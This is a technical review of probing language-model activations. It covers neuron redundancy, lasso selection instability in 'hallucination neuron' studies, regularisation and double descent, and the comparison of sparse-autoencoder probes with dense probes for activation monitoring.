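Text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages, can also be redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that removing up to half of the dimensions at random makes classification and retrieval only slightly worse. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that two embedding models classified text almost as well with only their first eight dimensions as with all of them, but another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points in one test when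 cut to 128 dimensions.

### Why accuracy levels off

In the earlier example of 4,000 weak units with independent noise, a probe with good weights improved with every unit it added. Suppose instead that the noise in any two units has a correlation of 0.01. Each unit still has a variance of 1 and separates the classes by 0.05. The sum of $k$ units then differs by $0.05k$ between the classes and has a variance of $k + 0.01k(k-1)$, so its squared separation is

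$$s^2 = \frac{(0.05k)^2}{k + 0.01k(k-1)} = \frac{0.0025\,k}{1 + 0.01(k-1)}$$

Because the units are all alike, no other weights would do better than equal ones.

| Units, $k$ | Separation, correlated noise | AUROC, correlated noise | AUROC, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

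A correlation of 0.01 between units is hard to notice in any one pair and barely affects a sum of ten, but over 4,000 units it lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.64. With this correlation, the separation cannot exceed 0.5 however many units the probe adds, and 300 units already provide three quarters of the maximum squared separation.

These units are effectively copies of one cue, as in the earlier comparison of distributed signals, and that cue separates the classes by 0.5. A stronger cue would raise the plateau to the levels in the medical study, but the squared separation would still need the same number of units to reach three quarters of its plateau value.

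The same reasoning explains why selection matters only for small sets. If some neurons copy the cue more clearly than others, the best 50 will outperform a random 50. As the sets grow, both kinds approach the same maximum performance, so the difference disappears.

The calculation assumes that the shared noise shifts the units in the same pattern as the property does. If the noise raised half the units and lowered the other half, a probe with suitable weights could cancel it. We would therefore expect the plateau in the medical study if the neurons share a few signals, but not if each responds to a separate cue, because separate cues would keep adding information.

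### Why a full layer can do worse than 500 of its neurons

The correlated noise explains why performance levels off, but not why it declines. With perfect weights, an extra neuron can't make a probe worse, because its weight could be zero. But in the medical study, probes on full layers had AUROCs 0.007 to 0.044 lower than probes on 500 random neurons, so the decline must come from how the weights were estimated.

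When a researcher adds neurons from best to worst, the later ones can add more error than signal, as in Fan and Fan's simulation. In a random order, the 5,000th neuron is on average as good as the 50th, so a difference-of-means probe would generally keep improving as it added neurons. If a ridge probe gets worse as it adds randomly chosen neurons, the more likely reason is that it had too little shrinkage and fitted accidental patterns in the training data.

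Statisticians call this kind of pattern double descent. As a model gets more features, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again. With squared-error loss, the peak comes when there are as many features as examples. With logistic loss, according to *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020), it comes when the training data become linearly separable, meaning some set of weights classifies every training example correctly.

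*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2019) analyzes unpenalized logistic regression on a subset of the available features. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the data become separable once the number of features per training example passes a threshold, which is always below one half. Each probe in the medical study had about 16,700 training examples, so the number of features per example was 0.03 for 500 neurons, about 0.66 for a layer of 11,008 neurons and about 0.85 for a layer of 14,336. Without enough shrinkage, the full-layer probes could therefore have fitted their training labels perfectly.

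The two models with the larger layers also lost the most accuracy, 0.038 and 0.044, compared with 0.007 and 0.024 for the others. This is consistent with overfitting, though four models are too few to establish a trend. The theory doesn't imply that a model with many features must be worse. In one example that Deng and colleagues calculated, the error was lowest beyond the peak.

The 4,000 correlated units can show how much shrinkage matters. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 training examples, half in each class. Fisher's rule without a penalty can represent a probe that has too little shrinkage. If the ideal squared separation is $\Delta^2$ and there are $n$ examples in total, the rule's separation is approximately

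$$s = \frac{\Delta^2\sqrt{1-k/n}}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4k/n}}$$

The difference-of-means probe represents the strongest possible shrinkage.

| Units, $k$ | Perfect weights | Difference of means | Fisher's rule, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 4,000 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The AUROC of Fisher's rule peaks around 200 units and then falls almost to chance, while the difference-of-means probe keeps improving. The curves in the medical study fell much less, probably because those probes did have a ridge penalty. Logistic loss may also have reduced the decline, since *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (2020) found that it makes the error less sensitive to the number of features near the peak.

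A well-chosen ridge penalty can remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression on random projections of independent features with equal variance. They proved that with the best penalty for each number of dimensions, adding dimensions never increases the expected error. They found the same when they classified pictures of clothing from 500 examples. With too small a penalty, the error rose and then fell as they added random features, but with the best penalty the peak disappeared. The proof doesn't cover logistic probes or correlated neurons, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

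The penalty in these studies may well have been too weak. Vankadaru and colleagues don't report its strength. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used the default setting of scikit-learn, a standard software library, regardless of the number of neurons. For regression with independent features, Nakkiran and colleagues give the best penalty as the number of features times the ratio of noise to signal variance. With 4,096 features and equal amounts of signal and noise, the best penalty is 4,096, and the default is roughly 4 on the same scale. Correlations between neurons can greatly change the best value, but the default is about a thousand times smaller.

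Results from both studies fit this explanation. In the medical study, the lasso probe had access to the same neurons and examples as the full-layer ridge probe, and its AUROC was 0.018 to 0.039 higher, so the extra neurons did little harm under a different penalty. On TriviaQA, the best linear probes of Derogar Odolou and colleagues used only 256 or 512 neurons. But a small neural network trained on about 4,000 selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for a linear probe on the same neurons. The network could use nonlinear patterns, but it also had rescaled inputs and stopped training early, which limits overfitting.

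No published experiment has tested this explanation directly for these probes. A researcher could test it by choosing the ridge penalty separately for each number of neurons. If the full layer then matched or beat 500 random neurons, the training method would have caused the decline. Overfitting could also explain part of the plateau, because growing overfitting can cancel the benefit of additional information.

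### Steering selected and random neurons

Selected neurons might still be better places to change the model's behaviour, even if they predict no better than random ones. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this by changing activations in a single layer while the model answered held-out questions. They either changed the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output or moved the activations along the first principal component or the difference between class averages. They used random neurons and unrelated directions as controls.

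Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.004 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so any extra effect of selection was small. Stronger interventions didn't reliably make the answers more or less correct. After a correction for multiple tests, targeted steering didn't differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

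Some of these tests were too small to be likely to detect an effect. Llama-3.1 gave only 89 hallucinated answers on the automatically generated PubMedQA set, so the held-out fifth contained about 18. Targeted steering also had no advantage on the exam questions, which produced far more hallucinated answers. The experiment tested only single-layer steering on short answers, so interventions across several layers might still work.

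Redundancy could explain why changing a few neurons has little effect, since the rest of the layer would still carry the signal. It doesn't explain why moving the whole layer along a direction also failed. Another possible reason is that the dataset mixes question types. A direction that distinguishes exam questions from yes-or-no questions would predict hallucinations in this dataset, but there is no reason why moving the layer along it should correct an answer.

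## Does sparse selection find the same neurons each time?

Calling a set of neurons "hallucination neurons" suggests that the model represents hallucination in those particular neurons. If so, refitting the probe on slightly different data, or with another sensible method, should select roughly the same ones. The redundancy found in the random-neuron experiments makes this doubtful, because when many neurons are interchangeable, a sparse probe can select different ones each time without losing accuracy.

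### Two nearly identical units

Suppose two units carry the same signal and a probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The ridge penalty is 1 if one unit has all the weight and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the two share it equally, so ridge splits the weight. The lasso penalty is 1 either way. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that ridge always gives identical units equal weights, while for the lasso any split is as good as any other.

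Real units are never exactly identical, so tiny differences in the sample decide which one the lasso favours. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the units, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ their correlations with the label. With squared-error loss and units on the same scale, a lasso solution with two positive weights must satisfy

$$w_1 - w_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.98$, a gap of 0.01 between $c_1$ and $c_2$ becomes a difference of 0.5 between the weights. But with $\lambda = 0.4$, the two weights in this example add up to only about 0.3, so the second would have to be negative, and the lasso sets it to zero instead. Ridge divides the gap by $1 - \rho + \lambda$ rather than $1 - \rho$, which keeps the difference between the weights small.

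| Correlations with the label | Lasso weights, $\lambda = 0.4$ | Ridge weights, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.30 and 0 | 0.171 and 0.161 |
| 0.49 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.30 | 0.161 and 0.171 |

With 300 examples, the gap between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, so a new sample can easily reverse it. In this example, though, the lasso keeps both units when the gap is below about 0.006.

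Statisticians had observed this behaviour for years before Faletto and Bien (2022) gave what they believe is the first precise proof, in *Cluster Stability Selection*. They studied an outcome that depends on a hidden variable and, less strongly, on a visible one. The researcher sees two equally noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the penalty relaxes, the lasso will very probably pick one copy, then the weaker visible variable, before it picks the other copy. Either copy is equally likely to come first.

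More data can make the lasso choose the same unit consistently, even when another unit predicts almost as well. With 30,000 examples, the standard error of the gap between the two units' correlations falls to about 0.001, so if the first unit's true correlation is higher by 0.01, the lasso will favour it practically every time. Although unstable selection is evidence that individual units are replaceable, stable selection therefore doesn't prove that they aren't.

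### A second look at the hallucination neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-Neurons study with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total. They took 2,000 questions from each of three sets also used in the original study. As in that study, they kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and fitted a lasso probe to the neurons' contribution scores. Unlike the original study, they labelled whole responses instead of individual tokens.

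| Question set | Gemma 3: neurons kept | Gemma 3: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons kept | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

A handful of neurons again predicted hallucinations, though only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say their results on the other two datasets exceed the original ones, but they compare how far AUROC rises above 0.5 with the original study's margins in accuracy, which are a different measure. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the probes may partly detect the model saying that it doesn't know.

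They then applied five diagnostics to the selected neurons. The table shows, for Gemma 3, the three that concern a single model and dataset. The overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The TriviaQA column has ten neurons because it comes from a separate run.

| Diagnostic | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Cause for concern |
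|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | Above 30% |
| Average overlap between five fits on resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | Below 0.7 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top of a ridge probe | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 | Below 50% |

The results of all three diagnostics are concerning on every dataset. The second tests repeatability most directly, and its overlap of 0.47 means two sets of ten share about six neurons. Two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share one, so the selection clearly follows a real signal. But it still replaces about four neurons in ten when the data change.

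Five resamples give only a rough estimate, but an independent study found nearly the same figure. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) refitted lasso probes with five random seeds in each of 60 experiments on five other models. The average overlap was 0.467, ranging from 0.351 to 0.640. They rightly took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron is essential.

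The correlation diagnostic is harder to interpret. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so the unselected one may be a poor substitute. With almost 350,000 candidates, many neurons may correlate this strongly with at least one other, and Cavus and colleagues don't report how common this is among neurons that the probe didn't select. But the highest correlation was 0.973, and a neuron that similar probably could replace the selected one.

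If the selected neurons have many copies, the lasso's selection should disagree with the ridge ranking. When 20 copies share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.05 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.1, even though the signal they share is far more important. The disagreement is therefore further evidence of redundancy, but a neuron's low rank in the ridge probe doesn't mean that the lasso was wrong to select it.

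### Different neurons, same signal

The fourth diagnostic compares the neurons selected on different datasets and models. In Gemma 3, the sets selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those selected on TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma 3's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set shared three neurons. One of these three, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also shared by Gemma 3's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets.

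These overlaps are far larger than we would expect if neurons were drawn at random from the whole model, but by that standard even a single shared neuron is highly significant. A more informative baseline would be the overlap between random sets of neurons that all predict hallucinations well.

The probes transferred between datasets better than the neuron selections did. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the sets selected on the two datasets had no neuron in common. This is good evidence that different neurons can carry the same signal. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was only 0.540, so it ranked the answers well but its decision threshold didn't transfer. The TriviaQA probe reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open.

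Transfer can also fail. Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes in six domains and found that the average AUROC dropped from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Their domains were much further apart, and included court rulings, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code. They also counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. There is little reason to expect a probe that detects invented trivia to also detect a wrong judgment about code.

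### Suppressing the selected neurons

For the remaining diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues intervened on the selected neurons by setting them to zero or doubling them while the model answered 500 held-out questions. They repeated this with five random seeds and used random neurons from the same layers as a control. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
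|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Both changes are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. But their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random-neuron control. Suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma, twice the size of the selected neurons' effect. The evidence for an effect specific to the selected neurons is therefore weak in Gemma and weaker in MedGemma.

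The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because if the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have made the answers more accurate. The reason may be that Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas the original study included only those with positive weights. Some of the suppressed neurons may therefore have been more active during correct answers.

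Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines. They acknowledge that they tested only one model family and didn't check whether the interventions damaged the model's general abilities. The most important missing experiment, which they propose themselves, is to intervene on unselected neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones. Those neurons would be a much harder control to beat than random neurons from the same layer.

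### How the penalty and the sample size affect agreement

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, measured the stability of selection more thoroughly. They trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell human writing from the output of six text generators. For each text, they took 768 numbers at one position in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream.

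For each generator, the experiment used six penalties and six sample sizes, and the lasso probe was fitted on 15 random draws of texts at every setting. The table shows the average overlap between the coordinates selected in different draws of GPT-2 texts, with the average number selected in brackets. Penalties are relative to the weakest.

| Penalty | 1,000 texts | 3,500 texts | 7,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
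| 50 | None kept | None kept | 0.93 (14) |
| 25 | None kept | 0.57 (12) | 0.83 (37) |
| 10 | 0.29 (3) | 0.53 (49) | 0.68 (103) |
| 5 | 0.31 (22) | 0.44 (97) | 0.66 (183) |
| 2.5 | 0.26 (53) | 0.41 (169) | 0.57 (289) |
| 1 | 0.19 (118) | 0.31 (307) | 0.49 (505) |

A strong penalty keeps only the coordinates with the clearest signal, and these tend to be the same in every draw. A weak penalty adds many coordinates that barely qualify, and small changes in the data change which of these are selected. Agreement also rises with the number of texts, but part of that rise is an artefact of larger draws overlapping more. Each generator's pool held about 10,000 texts, so two random draws of 7,500 share about three quarters of their texts, while two draws of 1,000 share about a tenth.

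For their main results, Blicharz and Grunwald used 7,500 texts and the penalty of 10. Among the settings that kept at least 50 coordinates, this one had the best agreement for the least stable generator. They fitted 15 probes per generator with cross-validation, and the average overlap ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. Between 45 and 62 coordinates appeared in at least 12 of the 15 fits. Probes using only these coordinates were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes using all 9,216.

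This selection is much more reproducible than in the hallucination studies, but it depends on the selection method. Blicharz and Grunwald also selected coordinates by their individual AUROC, and the resulting sets had an overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19 with the lasso's. For GPT-2, each method kept about 85 coordinates, but only about 15 were the same. The selection also depends on which model wrote the text. The stable sets for GPT-2 and GPT-4 shared no coordinates, although both probes detected machine-written text.

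### What the patching experiment tested

Blicharz and Grunwald also tested whether the selected coordinates affect the classification. They took the activations for a human text, replaced the selected coordinates with values from a machine-written text of the same genre, and classified the result with a ridge probe trained on all 9,216 coordinates. Depending on the generator, this changed the probe's classification to "machine" for 1.1% to 8.2% of the human texts, 10 to 16 times the rate when they replaced the same number of random coordinates. The reverse replacement changed 0.7% to 5.7% of classifications, 7 to 12 times the rate for random coordinates.

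They describe this as evidence of a causal role. But they edited stored activations, and BERT's later layers never processed the edited values. Because the probe is linear, replacing the coordinates in a set $S$ changes its score by exactly

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j \left(a_j^{\text{donor}} - a_j^{\text{target}}\right)$$

The result depends only on the activations and the probe's weights, so the experiment shows what the probe uses but not what BERT uses. It isn't surprising that coordinates chosen by one probe matter to another probe trained on the same labels.

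Replacing the selected coordinates with their average values lowered the ridge probe's accuracy by no more than 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. The probe was almost as accurate with only the other 9,100 or so coordinates, which is further evidence that the signal is redundant.

### Judging a ranking and a classifier separately

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) anticipated several of these problems. A probe's score depends on both the neuron ranking and the classifier, so the paper tested each ranking with different classifiers. The experiments used 768-number word representations from a multilingual version of BERT to predict grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number, in 156 combinations of property, language and layer.

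One study compared three rankings of neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe, the second added neurons one at a time according to how much they helped a classifier that assumes Gaussian activations, and the third used the differences between class means. The study also tested each ranking in reverse, along with a random ranking.

In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings all beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones, as they should. In the others, one classifier with a random or even reversed ranking did better than the other classifier with its own best ranking. With few neurons, the linear classifier was also more accurate with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own. A good classifier can therefore score highly even when the neurons are poorly chosen.

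Antverg and Belinkov found that the difference-of-means ranking was the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, its top 100 neurons in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 in common, while two random sets would share about 13. The Gaussian method's rankings were rarely consistent. The calculation with two near-identical units suggests why. Scoring each neuron separately gives copies of a useful neuron nearly the same score, so they all rank highly. In a method that searches for the best combination, a second copy adds little to a set that already includes the first.

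The difference-of-means ranking usually predicted less well than the other rankings but was the most effective for interventions. In one test on Spanish gender, shifting its top 50 neurons towards the other gender's average made the model output the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. The rest of the model processed the edited activations, unlike in the later patching experiment. Setting the same number of neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases, so an intervention may show no effect because it changes the neurons in the wrong way.

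### What stability selection can rescue

The instability of the lasso doesn't make selection useless, because a researcher can measure it and keep only what survives. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed fitting the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables that it selects in a large share of the fits. Suppose each fit selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average and the researcher keeps those that appear in more than a share $\pi$ of the fits. The expected number of false selections is then

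$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

The bound requires the threshold $\pi$ to be above one half. With 9,216 coordinates, 85 selected per fit and a threshold of 80%, the bound is about 1.3. This figure is only an illustration for the BERT study, whose fits used larger and more heavily overlapping samples than the bound assumes.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated stability selection on the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes in 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. A lasso with its penalty tuned for prediction selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six unshuffled genes were chosen before any shuffled one.

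The bound assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. Correlated neurons probably violate this, because a useless neuron that resembles a useful one is more likely to be picked than other useless neurons. Stability selection can also miss useful neurons when they are redundant, a problem statisticians call vote splitting. If ten neurons are equally good copies of a signal and the lasso picks one of them in each fit, each appears in about 10% of fits and none passes an 80% threshold. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations with ten close copies of an important hidden variable, ten weaker variables and 80 useless ones. Stability selection ranked the copies below many of the weaker variables, although any single copy would have been a better predictor. For most model sizes, it also predicted worse than the plain lasso.

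Faletto and Bien group the correlated variables and count how often the lasso picks at least one member of each group. Ten copies that each appear in 10% of fits then count as one group that appears in all of them. Faletto and Bien average the members of an important group, giving more weight to those that the lasso selects more often. The elastic net serves a similar purpose within a single fit. In the two-unit example, adding a ridge penalty of 1 to the lasso penalty gives weights of about 0.10 and 0.09, so both units stay in the probe. The elastic net's grouping effect is strongest for near copies, and Zou and Hastie's bound on the difference between two weights is almost four times as large at a correlation of 0.7 as at 0.98.

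A researcher can then claim that a certain group of neurons carries the signal, even if no single member does so reliably. This claim is weaker than the original one, and it becomes less informative as the group gets larger. If the group were 20 neurons out of 348,160, the signal would still be highly localised, but if it included half a layer, the claim would hardly differ from saying that the layer encodes the property in a distributed way. The groups should be formed from correlations between activations, without using the labels, because grouping neurons by how well they predict the label would make the result partly circular.

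The intervention that Cavus and colleagues propose could show whether the hallucination neurons matter individually or only as part of a correlated group. If suppressing the correlated substitutes changes the answers as much as suppressing the selected neurons does, the effect is shared across the group. If only the selected neurons have an effect, the case for locating it in them becomes much stronger, even though other neurons predict hallucinations just as well.

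## Does selection work better on sparse autoencoder features than on neurons?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A dictionary of learned directions might separate these features, and a probe could then use a few latents instead of thousands of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, which raised hopes that this would work.

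An SAE is also a fair way to test whether a signal is sparse, because its training fixes the coordinates without using the labels.

### How an SAE probe works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$, usually from the residual stream, they compute

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each $z_j$ is a latent and each $d_j$ is its direction in the original space. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most latents at zero. The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. JumpReLU does this to values below a threshold, and TopK does it to all but a fixed number of the largest values. The width of an SAE is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that are active on a token.

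Kantamneni and colleagues build a probe on the latents in four steps:

1. Run the language model on each labelled prompt and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Encode each recorded vector with the SAE.
3. Rank the latents by the absolute difference between their average values in the two classes.
4. Keep the top $k$ and fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them.

The table shows what selecting SAE latents could gain in the layer of 4,096 units described earlier, where one direction carries the whole signal. It gives the approximate AUROC for a latent that reads this direction exactly and for one whose direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with it. These values assume that step 3 picks the right latent, and they ignore the threshold.

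| Probe | 20 examples per class | 500 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, all units | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| One latent, exact direction | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| One latent, cosine of 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With few examples, even a badly aligned latent is far better than the dense probe, because SAE training has already approximated the direction. With more examples, the dense probe overtakes the latent, which can't improve. We therefore expect SAE probes to help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

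### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this expectation on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks included detecting a particular phrase, judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and judging whether one sentence implied another. They mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the baselines did best, with publicly available SAEs that had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They tried $k = 16$ and $k = 128$.

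The baselines on the raw activations were ridge-penalized logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks. Logistic regression most often performed best.

Rather than ask how often an SAE probe wins, they asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having one available. They called this test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then added the SAE probes to the set of candidates and repeated the procedure. The benefit is

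$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best on validation, with SAE probes}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best on validation, without})$$

The benefit can be negative if an SAE probe does well on the validation data by luck and then does worse than the baseline it replaced.

This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when labels are wrong or the type of text shifts, so in those conditions the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

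| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average benefit at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average benefit at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
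| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test prompts | SAE probe often worse |

The results for the first four conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs.

AUROC rose with the number of latents, $k$, on almost every dataset, and the rise was mostly smooth. If a property had its own few latents, AUROC would have jumped early and then leveled off. SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, presumably because they preserve more of the original activations, while SAE width made little difference. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, probe performance trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and the end of 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

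The scarce-data result is less clear-cut than the others because, with very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At the smallest sizes, the SAE probe was therefore chosen almost by default, so the comparison with the baseline reveals little about whether validation data could identify the cases where an SAE helps. But an advantage as large as the one in the 4,096-unit example would still have raised the average. The most likely reasons it didn't appear are that the latents are often poorly aligned with the property and that the dense probes learn faster than they would with independent noise.

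### Latents that fail on shifted data

The covariate-shift result is the most surprising, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues considered as explanations that the probe relied on irrelevant latents or that the relevant latents themselves failed on the new data.

To test the first, they had one language model describe the top eight latents for a task and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for detecting whether a passage answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

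The second explanation fits the living-room task well. One latent detected the phrase with an AUROC of about 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so it detects the English expression very well but the concept of a living room poorly. A dense probe can also use other information in the activations that relates to the concept.

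### Why the early results looked better

Kantamneni and colleagues initially reported more favourable results, which they revisit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their post about the later paper. SAE probes had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets when the researchers took the best test score among the methods. When they instead chose the method by validation score, they couldn't reliably tell which would do better, and they concluded that the earlier gains were probably luck.

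Choosing the probe with the best test score can substantially overstate its performance. Suppose six variants of a probe all have the same true AUROC, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the six scores will be, on average, about 0.013 too high. So the best score from many combinations of width and $k$ will tend to beat the score of a single baseline that is equally good.

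The other early advantages shrank when the researchers looked for a better baseline. For instance, they found that inspecting an ordinary logistic probe in a similar way could also expose faults in a dataset, which they had thought only SAE probes could do.

### Using every token

So far, the probes have used only the last token. An SAE probe can instead take each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. This suits latents because they are mostly zero. If a long message contains one violent sentence, a latent for violence will be active there, and the maximum will capture it. A coordinate of the residual stream is usually nonzero, so its maximum over hundreds of tokens may come from something irrelevant.

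*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from using this method to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. With the maximum over tokens, probes on latents matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on synthetic prompts. Probes on raw activations did better on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, probes on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for probes on raw activations.

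The translation result shows that latents can sometimes transfer across languages. It doesn't contradict the living-room example, because the study covers one task and the SAE's training data included extra text about biology.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the raw-activation baseline was too weak, since Bricken and colleagues had also taken the maximum of each residual-stream coordinate over tokens. They tested a stronger alternative that learns which tokens to read:

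$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is an ordinary dense probe direction. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could include the attention-based probe and both sides could choose between reading the last token and reading all tokens. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets but lists scores for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The attention-based probe therefore removed most of the apparent advantage, though the change involves only five datasets and the remaining wins may be real.

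### The evidence in favour of SAE probes

The most favourable large-scale comparison is OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, of which 64 were active on a typical token. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest mean differences.

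These probes generally outperformed dense probes on the last token, except on sentiment, where they did worse with few training examples. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better on sentiment, which suggests that the other tokens mostly added noise.

It is debatable whether this counts as a success for selection. The probes used only 0.2% of the latents, but that is still 1,000 units, and Tillman and Mossing found that lasso and ridge penalties performed no differently on them. The number of latents also made little difference overall. For harassment, ten latents were competitive when training data were plentiful, which is evidence that the signal is compact. For the other tasks, the gain may come more from combining information across tokens than from using few latents.

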